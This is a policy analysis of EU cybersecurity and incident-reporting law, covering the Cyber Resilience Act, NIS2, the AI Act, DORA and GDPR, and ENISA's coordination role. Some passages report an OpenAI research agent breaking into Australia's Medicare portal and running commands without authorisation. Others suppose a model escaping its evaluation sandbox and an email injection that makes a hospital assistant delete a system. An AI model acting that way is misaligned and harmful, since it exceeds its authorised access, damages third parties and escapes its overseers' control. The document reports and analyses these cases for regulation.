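The counter-argument is that defenders can search their own code first. A flaw that a manufacturer fixes before release needs no disclosure or emergency patch, and hospitals don't have to shut down equipment to install one. Manufacturers also have the source code, design documents and automated tests, which attackers usually lack when the software is closed-source. CERT-EU attributes the large number of flaws now being found to decades in which companies spent too little on security, and expects software to become safer as companies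 repair it.

This argument is strong for new software and for products that manufacturers still maintain. It is much weaker for a fifteen-year-old X-ray machine that no longer receives updates, or for a gateway that the hospital can patch only twice a year. Attackers are therefore likely to benefit before defenders do, and to keep that advantage longest where equipment is old.

CERT-EU's advice of April 2026 to the EU institutions and other organisations is meant to shorten that period. It has eight recommendations:

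1. Remove unnecessary services and old systems from the internet.
2. Keep software up to date and know what equipment you have.
3. Use AI to test your own systems, and have people check the results.
4. Improve detection and response for faster attacks.
5. Stop trusting users and devices merely because they are inside the network.
6. Put security testers, AI specialists, incident responders and analysts in one team.
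7. Follow the new legal and technical frameworks.
8. Repeat all this regularly.

The second recommendation is that organisations should fix critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet "within days, not weeks". If they cannot, they should immediately block attacks another way, for example with a firewall rule or by temporarily restricting access.

CERT-EU has tried the third recommendation itself. Using publicly available models, it built a system of AI agents that finds flaws in an application, writes a patch for each confirmed flaw and can submit it for review. The system consistently found real, exploitable flaws in software that organisations use every day, and CERT-EU reported them to the maintainers.

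### What volunteer maintainers have to do

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the two volunteers in the example have no duties as long as they do not supply the library commercially. They may ignore a vulnerability report, take a year to release a patch or abandon the project. Accepting donations does not change this if they are not trying to make a profit. Someone who only contributes code to another person's project has no duties either.

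Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a foundation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use may be an "open-source software steward". From December 2027, a steward must have a written security policy, encourage developers to report and handle vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities. The authorities cannot fine a steward under the Act. A company that sells a product containing the software has the full duties of a manufacturer.

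The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) found that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Cyber Resilience Act and unready for its deadline, according to *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026). Most volunteers will not break the law as a result, because the Act gives them no duties. But manufacturers must now show care in choosing components, and some will send questionnaires to the components' developers. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) covers how the reporting rules for companies also affect maintainers.

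The number of reports is a more immediate problem for volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their rewards for reported flaws in January 2026, and the HackerOne platform later suspended a larger reward programme for open-source software. Both had received too many AI-generated reports of mixed quality. By July, industry was telling ENISA that the reports had become much better. This only partly helps maintainers, because they can't dismiss a good report and have to fix the flaw it describes.

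*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI coding tools, which give maintainers more code to review while many projects lack reliable funding. In November, after serious flaws in the programming language PHP and the web server NGINX, Robin Bender Ginn, who runs the OpenJS Foundation, told Politico, "We're running on fumes." *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (Slashdot, 2026) relays the interview and a remark by ENISA's director that the agency still sees false positives.

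Some in the open-source world want manufacturers to fund maintainers' security work. Eclipse Foundation's *ORC's Joint Statement* proposes doing this through the voluntary security attestations for open-source software that Article 25 of the Act lets the Commission set up. In return, manufacturers would get reliable information for their own risk assessments. Others want public funding, and OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026), sent to the Commission in May, called for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund to maintain the open-source software that Europe depends on.

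### The EU's response

**The European Vulnerability Database.** NIS2 requires ENISA to run this public database, which opened in May 2025. It describes known flaws, the products affected and the available patches, and marks flaws that attackers are already using. The European Commission has asked ENISA to adapt it to AI-assisted discovery and to connect it better with national and global databases. The Open Source Initiative's *Keeping Europe safe and advancing Open Source* welcomes a European database because the CVE catalogue depends on one government's funding, but criticises the poor alignment between the two. A hospital that finds the same flaw under two numbers may investigate it twice, or may not realise that its scanner's alert and its supplier's warning refer to the same flaw.

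**Disclosure policies.** Under Key Action 5, Member States should update their national disclosure policies, and the NIS Cooperation Group should revise its guidance on them. The EU should also review whether the international standards behind these policies still suit current threats. The Commission does not propose a new deadline to replace the customary 90 days. A shorter deadline would put pressure on slow companies, but volunteers who already have hundreds of reports would fall further behind. One solution would be to give companies less time than volunteers and require AI-assisted finders to include a working test and a suggested patch. *Preparedness can't wait* (Świeboda, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, also recommends that disclosure rules adapt quickly without revealing methods that would help attackers. It is unclear how many Member States had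 revised their policies by December.

**The Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign.** For Key Action 6, ENISA is to list the open-source components that matter most to critical infrastructure and match their maintainers with sponsors, which could be governments, CERT-EU, manufacturers or operators such as power companies. Joining is voluntary, and sponsors can offer skilled staff or AI models and tools. ENISA will also catalogue AI services that help fix vulnerabilities.

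An engineer who checks reports and tests patches shortens the maintainer's queue, whereas a sponsor that only runs a model over the code and sends in the results adds to it. Maintainers also have to be careful about whom they trust. In 2024, a contributor to the compression tool XZ Utils hid a backdoor in it after spending about two years gaining its maintainer's trust. ENISA could reduce this risk by checking sponsors' identities, but maintainers would still need to review their code.

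Key Action 7, the Grand Challenge, is a competition to build an AI system that helps security teams through the whole repair process, with tests in realistic conditions. Competitors can draw on earlier work such as Google DeepMind's CodeMender agent, which, according to CERT-EU, had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by April. Proving that a patch removes the flaw without changing anything else is harder than producing one, and ENISA expects this checking to become a bottleneck of its own. The competition should therefore assess whether patches are correct as well as how many are produced.

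The Commission promised to start both the campaign and the competition in the last quarter of 2026, so neither was late at the beginning of December. By then, the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026) had closed a EUR 20 million call, related to but separate from the Grand Challenge, for research on secure software and hardware development.

### Deciding what to patch first

Until repair gets faster, most organisations will have more flaws than they can fix. Many sort them by severity score, which runs from 0 to 10 and measures how bad a flaw could be, not how likely attackers are to exploit it. ENISA recommends two further aids. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement shows customers whether a flaw in a component affects the product that contains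 it.

Suppose a hospital's technicians have 40 hours for patching this week and six flaws on their list. They first cross out any flaw that a VEX statement rules out. Next they patch any exposed system that attackers are already targeting. They rank the rest by the loss they can expect to avoid per hour of work:

(chance of attack × damage) ÷ hours to patch

All figures in this example are invented.

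| System with the flaw | Severity | Chance of attack in 30 days | Damage | Hours | Loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | 9.1 | Attacks under way | – | 6 | Patch at once |
| Public website | 7.5 | 30% | EUR 50,000 | 2 | EUR 7,500 |
| PDF reader on laptops | 7.8 | 12% | EUR 200,000 | 4 | EUR 6,000 |
| Patient-records server | 8.8 | 4% | EUR 2 million | 16 | EUR 5,000 |
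| Infusion-pump controllers | 9.8 | 1% | EUR 3 million | 30 | EUR 1,000 |
| X-ray viewer | 9.0 | None, according to the VEX statement | – | – | Cross out |

The technicians patch the first four systems in 28 hours. This avoids an expected loss of EUR 119,000, not counting the gateway. If they had followed the severity scores, they would have spent 30 hours on the pumps and six on the gateway, and had time left only for the PDF reader. That would have avoided an expected loss of EUR 54,000, again not counting the gateway.

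The technicians should not leave the pumps unprotected, because money is a poor measure of injury to a patient. A sensible rule is to put temporary protection in place the same week for any flaw that could hurt someone, whatever its rank. The technicians can use the remaining 12 hours to move the pumps to a separate part of the network and limit who can connect to them, and then schedule the patch.

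EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw anywhere, so the technicians should also lower that figure for a server that nobody can reach from the internet. New scores appear daily, and a flaw can move up the list overnight when someone publishes an exploit. ENISA warns that attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. If an intruder could get from the website to the patient records, the technicians should count the damage to the records when they rank the website's flaws.

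If new flaws keep arriving faster than the technicians can patch them, ranking the flaws won't clear the list. The hospital then has to pay for more technician hours, remove software it doesn't need or let some updates install automatically. The PDF reader is a good first choice for automatic updates, because a failed update would only inconvenience a few people for a morning.

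## Reporting incidents under several laws at once

If attackers exploit a flaw before anyone has patched it, several organisations may have to tell the authorities. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into the Spanish hospital's network through its infusion-pump gateway. The hospital may have to file separate reports under NIS2 and data protection law. The gateway's manufacturer may have to file one under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the model's provider may have to file one under the AI Act. These reports go to different authorities, and the earliest are due within 24 hours.

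### Who reports, to whom and by when

The periods in the table start when the organisation becomes aware of the event, unless the table gives another starting point. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | First report | Second report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk (periods from the Code of Practice) | Provider | Serious incident involving the model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Every 4 weeks until resolved | 60 days after the incident is resolved |
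| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| Cyber Resilience Act, vulnerabilities | Manufacturer | Actively exploited vulnerability | National CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix is available |
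| Cyber Resilience Act, incidents | Manufacturer | Severe incident affecting a product's security | National CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours | 72 hours | 1 month after the second report |
| NIS2 | Organisation covered by the directive | Significant incident | National CSIRT or supervisor | 24 hours | 72 hours | 1 month after the second report |
| DORA | Financial entity | Major incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first report | 1 month after the second report |
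| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours, where feasible | In stages, as facts emerge | No fixed date |

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report incidents "without undue delay", but only the Code sets deadlines in days. These run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. A provider that has not signed the Code could defend a different timetable, though it would have to explain to the AI Office why it needed longer than its competitors.

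The reporting duty for high-risk systems begins with the postponed rules for those systems, in December 2027 at the earliest. An organisation that uses such a system must inform the provider of an incident immediately. To avoid duplicate reporting, the AI Act requires the provider of an Annex III system to report only infringements of fundamental rights if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting on that provider.

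ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that the Cyber Resilience Act's duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Member States may set stricter rules under NIS2, so a hospital should check its national law. If an incident is ongoing when the final NIS2 report is due, the hospital sends a progress report at that point and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

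### Serious and significant incidents

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

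Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data in computer systems or of the services they provide. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the organisation's services, financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people or companies. The AI Act, by contrast, requires actual harm.

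An event can therefore meet one definition but not the other. Suppose an AI system that sorts emergency patients by urgency places a man with a heart attack at the end of the queue, and he dies. This is a serious incident under the AI Act. But it would not normally be an incident under NIS2, because nobody broke into any system, the software ran as usual and the records were intact.

Suppose a malicious email tricks a hospital's AI assistant into deleting the appointment system, and staff need two days to restore it from a backup. The disruption is severe enough to require reporting under NIS2. If no patient is harmed, this is probably not a serious incident under the AI Act, because the hospital could reverse the disruption.

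Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an incident is "severe" if it affects, or could affect, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code into the product or its users' networks. Under DORA, an incident in finance is "major" if it affects critical services and also passes thresholds such as the number of customers hit or the length of the outage. Malicious access that may lead to a loss of data can be enough without meeting those thresholds.

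### A near miss during an evaluation

Suppose a model under test escapes its sandbox and tries to reach a real company's website, but a firewall blocks the connection. Nobody is harmed, so the AI Act requires no incident report. Under NIS2, this is a "near miss", which organisations can report voluntarily. Under the Code, a signatory reports near misses only if a serious incident follows and they are part of a pattern connected with it. The signatory may still have to update its Model Report if the near miss undermines the reasons it gave for releasing the model.

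The answer could change if the model first takes over another computer on the developer's own network, because it has then compromised a real system. If NIS2 covers the developer and the model could have severely disrupted the developer's services from that computer, the developer must send an early warning within 24 hours, even if its engineers stopped the model within a minute.

Compulsory reports of near misses would give authorities warning of containment failures like those testers had in 2026. They could also overwhelm the AI Office, because developers run many tests and blocked connections are far more common than break-ins. A regular summary of near misses, with details of the few that came close to affecting a real victim, would probably be more useful than a report on each.

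### Criminals who use a model that works as designed

In the hospital example, the model may have done nothing unusual. A gang could ask it to explain an error message, translate an email and tidy up a script, and then use the results to lock the patient records. If a patient dies because the staff cannot look up her allergies, does the model's provider have to report the incident?

On a narrow reading of the AI Act, criminal misuse of a model is not a serious incident, because the system neither malfunctioned nor had an incident of its own. A wider reading that includes misuse seems better, because the definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, and includes harm that follows "indirectly". Misuse by criminals is also among the systemic risks that a provider must assess. The Code supports the wider reading because it requires a report when the model was involved, directly or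 indirectly. The provider would have ten days to report after learning of that involvement.

The wider reading needs a limit, however, because few people would want a report from every company whose model translated a ransom note. A sensible test is whether the model gave the criminals something they would have struggled to get elsewhere. Assessors judge such risks the same way before a model is released.

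In many cases the provider will never find out that its model was used. NIS2 requires the hospital to report the attack and to indicate in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious act, but not to work out which tools the attackers used. If the gang ran an open-weight model on its own computer, the provider has no logs to check. Under the Code, signatories are expected to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news and research, but this helps only if someone else has already identified the model.

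### The breach of the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website without a criminal directing it. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian Eastern time, it entered the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

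OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, and used an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the message almost 36 hours later. According to the email, the model had found a way to make the server run commands without a password. It had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the intrusion nine days after the email.

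When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public, he said that at that stage no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised, admitted that it should have handled its response better and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

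### The same breach in a European portal

Suppose the portal had belonged to an Austrian health agency covered by NIS2, and the same events had happened at the same local dates and times. The developer has signed the Code. The portal runs on a commercial software product, and the agency tells the manufacturer about the flaw at noon on 15 September. The entries in the right-hand column hold only if each duty applies, which is doubtful in several cases.

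| Date and time | Event | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 19 June, about 04:30 | The agent enters the portal | None, because nobody is aware of it |
| Wed 12 August | The developer has documented the intrusion | None yet, but the Code's period has started |
| Mon 17 August | – | Developer's first report to the AI Office, for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Thu 10 September, 02:42 | The developer's email reaches the agency | None yet |
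| Fri 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's staff read the email | None yet, but the NIS2 and GDPR periods start |
| Sat 12 September, 14:12 | – | Agency's early warning under NIS2 |
| Mon 14 September, 14:12 | The agency has begun to check the flaw | Agency's NIS2 notification, and its GDPR report if personal data were involved. The developer's four-weekly update is due by the end of the day |
| Tue 15 September, 12:00 | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the manufacturer | None yet, but the Cyber Resilience Act's periods start |
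| Wed 16 September, 12:00 | – | Manufacturer's early warning |
| Fri 18 September, 12:00 | – | Manufacturer's full notification |
| Wed 14 October | – | Agency's final NIS2 report, if it sent the notification on 14 September |
| 14 days after a fix is available | – | Manufacturer's final report |

A private health insurer would have had less time to report, because DORA covers insurers. If its staff had read the email at 14:12 on the Friday and classified the incident as major at 18:00, the first report would have been due four hours later, at 22:00.

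The developer's duty to report is the least certain. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed and, as far as anyone knows, the agent saw no personal data, so the breach fits none of the four harms in the AI Act. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as a separate category with a five-day reporting deadline, but a voluntary code cannot widen the definition in the law. The agent was also internal, and the Act may not apply to a model its developer never meant to sell. A cautious signatory would still have reported by 17 August, though it would have had a defence if it had not.

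The main question for the agency is when it became aware of the incident. Under NIS2, the most reasonable answer is when someone read the email, because the early warning exists for incidents that nobody yet understands. Counting from the email's arrival would make the early warning due at 02:42 on Friday, before anyone had opened the message. Counting from the confirmation on Tuesday would let an organisation delay the deadline by investigating slowly. The GDPR is slightly more flexible, because European data protection authorities accept a short investigation to establish whether personal data has been breached.

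The agency would also have to decide whether the incident was significant. The agent disrupted nothing, and a statistics website can be offline for a day without affecting patients. But anyone who can run commands on a server may be able to delete its contents or use it to reach other machines. The agency should report the incident if the server was connected to the payment system, but could reasonably treat reporting as voluntary if the server was isolated.

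The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that a "malicious actor" has exploited. Its preamble excludes flaws that people find through good-faith testing. An AI agent that breaks in to finish a research task fits neither description well, so it is unclear whether the manufacturer must report. Reporting is the safer course, because the flaw was real and the manufacturer cannot know whether criminals have found it too.

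Even if every duty had applied, none would have required OpenAI to tell the agency. But the AI Office would have known by 17 August, 24 days before the email, and could have warned the agency, because the Code requires the report to identify the victim. Only better monitoring, not a reporting deadline, could have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agent had done. The clearest gain from EU law would have been earlier help from the national CSIRT, which could have started on Saturday 12 September, a week before Australia's cybersecurity coordinator heard of the breach.

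### ENISA's Single Reporting Platform

Manufacturers report under the Cyber Resilience Act through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA runs. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed on 14 September that the platform was live. The hospital and the health agency cannot use it for their NIS2 reports, and an AI provider cannot use it for reports to the AI Office.

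A manufacturer files each report once, to ENISA and one national CSIRT, normally the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That CSIRT forwards the report without delay to its counterparts in every Member State where the product is available. Open-source software stewards also report to ENISA and a national CSIRT, to the extent that they help develop the product.

The CSIRT that first receives a report may delay forwarding it in exceptional circumstances, under conditions set by a 2026 Commission regulation. For example, it may wait when the manufacturer is days from a patch, because every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA initially receives only general information about the product and the exploit.

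### The proposal for a single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to apply the same idea to other laws. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package on data and cybersecurity that is separate from the AI Act amendments adopted in 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls the principle "report once, share many". An organisation would file reports at one EU entry point run by ENISA, which would pass the information to the authorities responsible under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and some other laws.

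Merging reports would help most in the first days of an attack, when the people who can explain the incident are also trying to stop it. An organisation that has to enter the same facts twice, in different forms, has less time for repairs, and the two versions may conflict. The financial saving would be small. If the entry point halved reporting costs, 160,000 organisations under NIS2 would save about EUR 41.5 million a year in total, or roughly EUR 260 each.

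A shared website would not by itself align the deadlines or definitions. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, calls for a single template, consistent timelines and the inclusion of the AI Act, which the Commission left out of the entry point. Unless the AI Act is included, the developer in the Austrian example would still report separately.

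France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the entry point itself. Their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) argues that victims trust their national CSIRT, which helps them during the attack as well as taking their report, and that most organisations operate in one or a few countries and would gain little from an EU system. They also warned that collecting information on the weaknesses of public and private bodies from 27 countries in one place would create "a very significant risk" to national security, and that a failure of the system could stop reporting everywhere. But they agreed with industry that the EU should align deadlines, templates and definitions.

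The worry about concentration is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to the Single Reporting Platform, which already exists. Reports there can concern flaws that attackers are using and nobody can yet patch, whereas a NIS2 report often describes an attack that is over. The Cyber Resilience Act reduces the danger by requiring only general information within 72 hours and leaving the full description until after a fix is available. That protection is weaker than it used to be, because an intruder who learned that a certain product had an exploitable flaw in its login page could tell an AI model where to search.

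Splitting the reports among national systems affects how much a single breach can expose more than it affects the average loss. If, for illustration, each system had a 1% chance of a breach in a year, one central system would have a 1% chance of exposing all 27 countries' reports. With 27 independent national systems, the chance of at least one breach would be about 24%, but it would usually expose only one country's reports. The split doesn't offer this protection for a product sold throughout the EU, because every national CSIRT normally receives the same report and an intruder needs to break into only one CSIRT's system.

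The governments largely prevailed in the Council, where ministers of the Member States negotiate EU laws. By June, more than a dozen countries supported a compromise for national entry points, according to Pisonero Hernández's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Under the compromise, ENISA would run only an information point, and the national systems would have to work together. ENISA would also develop open-source software that countries could use for their entry points, according to the Council Presidency's draft, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The same draft would limit GDPR reports to breaches likely to result in a high risk to people and extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. Under those rules, the Austrian agency might not have had to report, and if it did, it would have had until Tuesday afternoon.

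The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times confirms that it replaces the EU entry point with an entry point in each Member State and an EU information point (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations can start only when the Parliament has its own position. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' organisation, reported in December that the Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the EPP (*Digital Omnibus*). The proposed 96-hour deadline is therefore not yet law, and an organisation that discovers a breach of personal data still has 72 hours to report it.

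## Sharing threat intelligence and coordinating the response through ENISA

An incident report protects other organisations only if someone passes on what the victim learned. If the Spanish hospital finds out which server its attackers used, a Portuguese hospital can block that server before the same gang attacks. Security staff call such information threat intelligence. Under EU law, sharing it is mostly voluntary, and the EU's networks for doing so mainly connect governments with each other. AI providers can see criminals using their models, but they have no established role in those networks.

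### What organisations share

| Type of intelligence | Example | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Technical traces ("indicators of compromise") | The address of the attackers' server, or the hash of a malicious program | Often hours or days, because attackers can replace both |
| Methods | The gang enters through the infusion-pump gateway, creates an account named after a printer and copies files at night | Months or longer, because attackers have to change how they work |
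| Warnings | "Attackers are using this flaw. Disconnect the gateway until there is a patch" | Until users have installed the patch |

An AI model can write a new version of a malicious program for every victim at almost no cost, so the hash of a program found in Spain may not match any file in Portugal. Descriptions of attackers' methods have therefore become more valuable, though they are also harder to use. A firewall can block an address automatically, but someone has to work out what a method would look like in a hospital's logs.

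Senders usually mark intelligence with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that limit who may see it:

- **TLP:RED**: only the people who receive it
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT**: only the recipient's organisation
- **TLP:AMBER**: the recipient's organisation and those of its clients who need to know
- **TLP:GREEN**: the recipient's wider community, such as all hospitals, but not the public
- **TLP:CLEAR**: anyone.

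The labels are a convention. The Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) describes them as an informal non-disclosure agreement. The main consequence of ignoring a label is that others stop sharing information with whoever ignored it. Classified information follows separate, binding rules. Senders often choose a label that is too strict, and a RED warning is of little use to a hospital if the person who receives it is not allowed to tell the engineer who runs the firewall.

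### The legal basis

Article 29 of NIS2 requires Member States to ensure that organisations can exchange intelligence voluntarily. The article, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, lists threats, near misses, vulnerabilities, attackers' techniques and advice on configuring security tools among the information they can share. Organisations outside the directive's scope may take part where relevant, so an AI developer could join a group of hospitals or power companies.

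*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* requires the organisations it covers to tell their supervisor when they join or leave a sharing arrangement. In Finland, an arrangement can be as simple as a mailing list that the national CSIRT maintains for one industry, according to *Frequently asked questions* (2026) by Fimea, the country's medicines agency.

Article 45 of DORA similarly lets banks and insurers exchange threat intelligence within trusted communities of financial entities, under rules that protect business secrets and personal data. They must notify their supervisor that they take part. Members can also agree on how to involve public authorities and technology suppliers.

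Article 30 of NIS2 matters most for AI providers. It lets any organisation, whether or not the directive covers it, voluntarily notify a CSIRT of significant incidents, threats and near misses. A US company that sees someone using its model against a Spanish hospital can therefore already warn the Spanish CSIRT under existing EU law.

### Why companies hold back

A company that shares intelligence bears the risks, while other companies get most of the benefit. News of a break-in may reach its customers, or lawyers acting for people whose data the attackers stole. The traces the attackers left may contain personal data, such as the name of the employee whose account they took over, so sharing arrangements must comply with EU data protection law. They must also comply with EU competition law, so competitors who meet regularly to discuss their systems have to be careful about what else they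 discuss. The EU's legislators acknowledged in the preamble to NIS2 that uncertainty about competition and liability rules had discouraged sharing.

Companies may also fear that their supervisor will use what they share against them. NIS2 partly addresses this fear, because a voluntary notification cannot in itself create additional obligations for the company that sends it. But the supervisor may still learn that the company's security was poor. It is also sometimes sensible not to share, because attackers who discover that defenders know about their server will move to another one, and investigators will lose the chance to watch them.

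Governments also limit what they share. In a September 2026 report on the EU's response to major cyber incidents, the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, concluded that EU measures were only "partially effective", according to RTP's *Falhas na partilha de informação dificultam resposta da UE a ciberataques* (2026). *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the auditors identified inadequate information sharing as the main weakness of a EUR 1.4 billion effort. Two of the causes were national security laws that restrict what governments may share and the slow adoption of NIS2 into national law.

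According to the same article, ENISA's September report drew on 8,257 incidents, but the agency could identify how the attackers got in for only about 5% of intrusions. The 60% figure for intrusions that began with an exploited vulnerability covers only that small group and may not hold for the rest.

### The networks and their tasks

| Body | Who takes part | Task |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRTs Network | National CSIRTs and CERT-EU, with the Commission as an observer | Exchanges technical information on incidents, threats and vulnerabilities |
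| EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network | National cyber crisis authorities, with the Commission as a member or observer | Assesses the effects of large incidents, coordinates their management and briefs politicians |
| NIS Cooperation Group | Member States, the Commission and ENISA | Agrees policy and guidance, and does not manage live incidents |
| CERT-EU | Its own staff, serving the EU's institutions | Handles their incidents and exchanges intelligence with national CSIRTs |
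| Cross-border cyber hubs | National hubs from at least three Member States each | Pool data in order to detect attacks earlier |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Private companies that the EU has vetted and contracted | Helps governments and EU institutions respond to serious incidents |

ENISA provides the secretariat for the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe. It organises their work and maintains their tools, but the members decide what to share.

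CERT-EU shows what a team can learn by closely following a defined group of organisations. In 2025 it tracked 174 threat actors, up from 110 the year before, and found that the EU's institutions were critically exposed to five of them. Attackers targeted 198 software products that the institutions use, an increase of 80%. A small hospital could not produce such an analysis itself and would have to get it from its national CSIRT or other hospitals.

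The last two bodies in the table come from the Cyber Solidarity Act. The hubs are the main part of its European Cybersecurity Alert System, which should help analysts in several countries recognise when data that looks unremarkable in each country is part of a single campaign. The auditors found that two of the hubs, ATHENA and ENSOC, had not begun to operate because of delays in buying equipment and services. The system also lacked cooperation agreements, technical standards and a common way of classifying information.

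The Reserve, which ENISA manages, is further along. Telecompaper's *EU includes Ukraine in Cybersecurity Reserve* reports that the Council also opened it to Ukraine in June 2026. The Council expects the Reserve's companies to begin work within 24 hours of a request. They help a government investigate and recover from an attack, but they cannot speed up its detection.

### An AI-driven attack on hospitals in three countries

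The Council's 2025 blueprint sets out how these bodies should work together. It is a recommendation, so Member States may depart from it. They remain primarily responsible for responding to attacks on their territory. An incident counts as large-scale if it exceeds one Member State's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two. It becomes a cyber crisis if it stops the EU's internal market from working properly or seriously endangers public security or safety in several countries.

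Suppose a gang uses an AI agent to attack hospitals that use the German infusion-pump gateway. The agent starts attacking a new hospital in Spain, Portugal or Italy every 20 minutes. The times below are invented, but the steps follow the blueprint.

| Time | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 02:00 | The agent enters the first hospital, in Spain | – |
| 06:30 | Staff find the patient records locked and call the Spanish CSIRT | National |
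| 09:00 | The CSIRT sends the server's address and a description of the method to the CSIRTs Network, marked TLP:AMBER | Technical |
| 11:00 | The Portuguese and Italian CSIRTs have warned their hospitals and found intrusions in some of them | Technical |
| 13:00 | The CSIRTs Network advises EU-CyCLONe that the incident is probably large-scale, and EU-CyCLONe decides to activate its procedures | Operational |
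| 15:00 | Portugal asks for help from the Reserve, which should start by 15:00 on Tuesday | Operational |
| 18:00 | EU-CyCLONe reports how many hospitals are turning patients away. The Presidency of the Council opens a page where governments and EU institutions share information | Political |
| Tuesday | If the harm is spreading, the Presidency can activate the EU's arrangements for political crisis response | Political |

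The manufacturer would meanwhile report the exploited flaw through the Single Reporting Platform, and ENISA would have to tell EU-CyCLONe if the report was relevant to the crisis. Europol could help national police look for the gang. If a state was behind the attack, the Council could consider sanctions under its regime for cyberattacks, which it last amended in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/2546* of 16 November 2026. Afterwards, the Commission or EU-CyCLONe could ask ENISA to review the incident, but only with the approval of the Member State concerned.

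By 11:00, when the warnings have gone out, the agent has attacked 27 hospitals. If the Spanish CSIRT had sent out the traces automatically ten minutes after the hospital's call, that faster sharing alone would have cut the number to 14. If the first hospital had noticed the intruder within 20 minutes and shared the traces ten minutes later, the agent would have attacked only two. ENISA cites industry research in which attackers took a median of 72 minutes to get from first access to stealing data. At that pace, the first hospital would have lost its data by 03:12, more than three hours before its staff noticed anything.

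The blueprint leaves several decisions to the participants. The Council only encourages Member States to share information on significant incidents, and each network decides when to activate. The two networks should agree on joint procedures without delay, but the auditors found that a lack of formally defined roles was hampering their cooperation. EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on a common scale for incident severity. Until it does, the Spanish authorities might call the attack severe while the Italian authorities call the same damage moderate.

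Member States tested the blueprint in the Cyber Europe 2026 exercise. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* describes a scenario in which attackers compromised port navigation systems, stopped cross-border trains and held transport authorities to ransom. The exercise was also the first in the Cyber Europe series to test the Reserve, and participants had to follow ENISA's procedures for requesting help. Exercises are a good way to check whether people know whom to contact, but a weaker test of whether governments would share embarrassing details during a real attack, because a simulated attack gives them nothing to hide.

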